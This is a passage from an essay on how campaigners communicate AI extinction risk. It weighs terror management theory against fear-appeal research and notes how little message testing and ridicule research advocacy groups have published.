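Trippenbach and colleagues give a psychological reason for avoiding talk of extinction. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death protect themselves by clinging to what they already believe. On this view, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets attention but then makes most people look away. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

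They admit that they are inferring all this from other subjects and have no direct evidence about AI. The theory itself is also in some doubt. When 21 laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments on about 2,200 people, they found little or no effect from thinking about death. At Harvard, people new to the subject mostly moved towards Soares's view and none moved away from it, though people inclined to avoid such a title probably didn't attend.

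Research on other frightening messages is more useful. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, many of them about health. Frightening messages usually influenced people as intended, and worked better when they also told people what they could do. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

If this applies to AI, blunt warnings need not leave people feeling helpless, but campaigners should offer a remedy that people believe in. ControlAI does this by following its warning with a ready-made way to contact a lawmaker. Evan Hubinger's warning of September 2026 came with no such remedy, so Scott Bessent's complaint about "alarmism without solutions" was reasonable advice about how to give a warning.

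However, asking someone to help stop superintelligence is different from telling them to stop smoking, which they can do alone. None of the studies of AI messages asked people whether they felt able to do anything about the danger. The Harvard survey asked how confident people were in their estimates, but someone can be very confident that humanity is doomed and still see no point in writing to an MP.

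Few groups seem to have publicly tested their own messages. The Seismic Foundation and the Existential Risk Observatory have, as has Soares, with a survey at one event. The AI Policy Institute publishes polls about policies, not comparisons of ways to describe the danger. ControlAI counts how many people sign after hearing its message but hasn't published a comparison with any other message. All of these groups began with a view about what works, so it would be better if someone with no stake in the answer ran the tests.

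There is even less evidence about ridicule. Blunt warnings are easy to mock, and the investor Brad Gerstner complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. But campaigners who choose milder subjects get mocked too. Opponents of SB 1047 brought up *The Terminator* even though the bill was mostly about safety plans. Trump treated complaints about data centres and fears of extinction as parts of the same supposed campaign in his September posts, Outlook India reports, so he included even people who talked only about electricity bills.

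More than 125 British politicians signed a statement that mentions extinction, despite any fear of ridicule. About half of the uncommitted politicians ControlAI briefed did not sign. Fear of ridicule may have stopped some of them, but nobody seems to have published their reasons.
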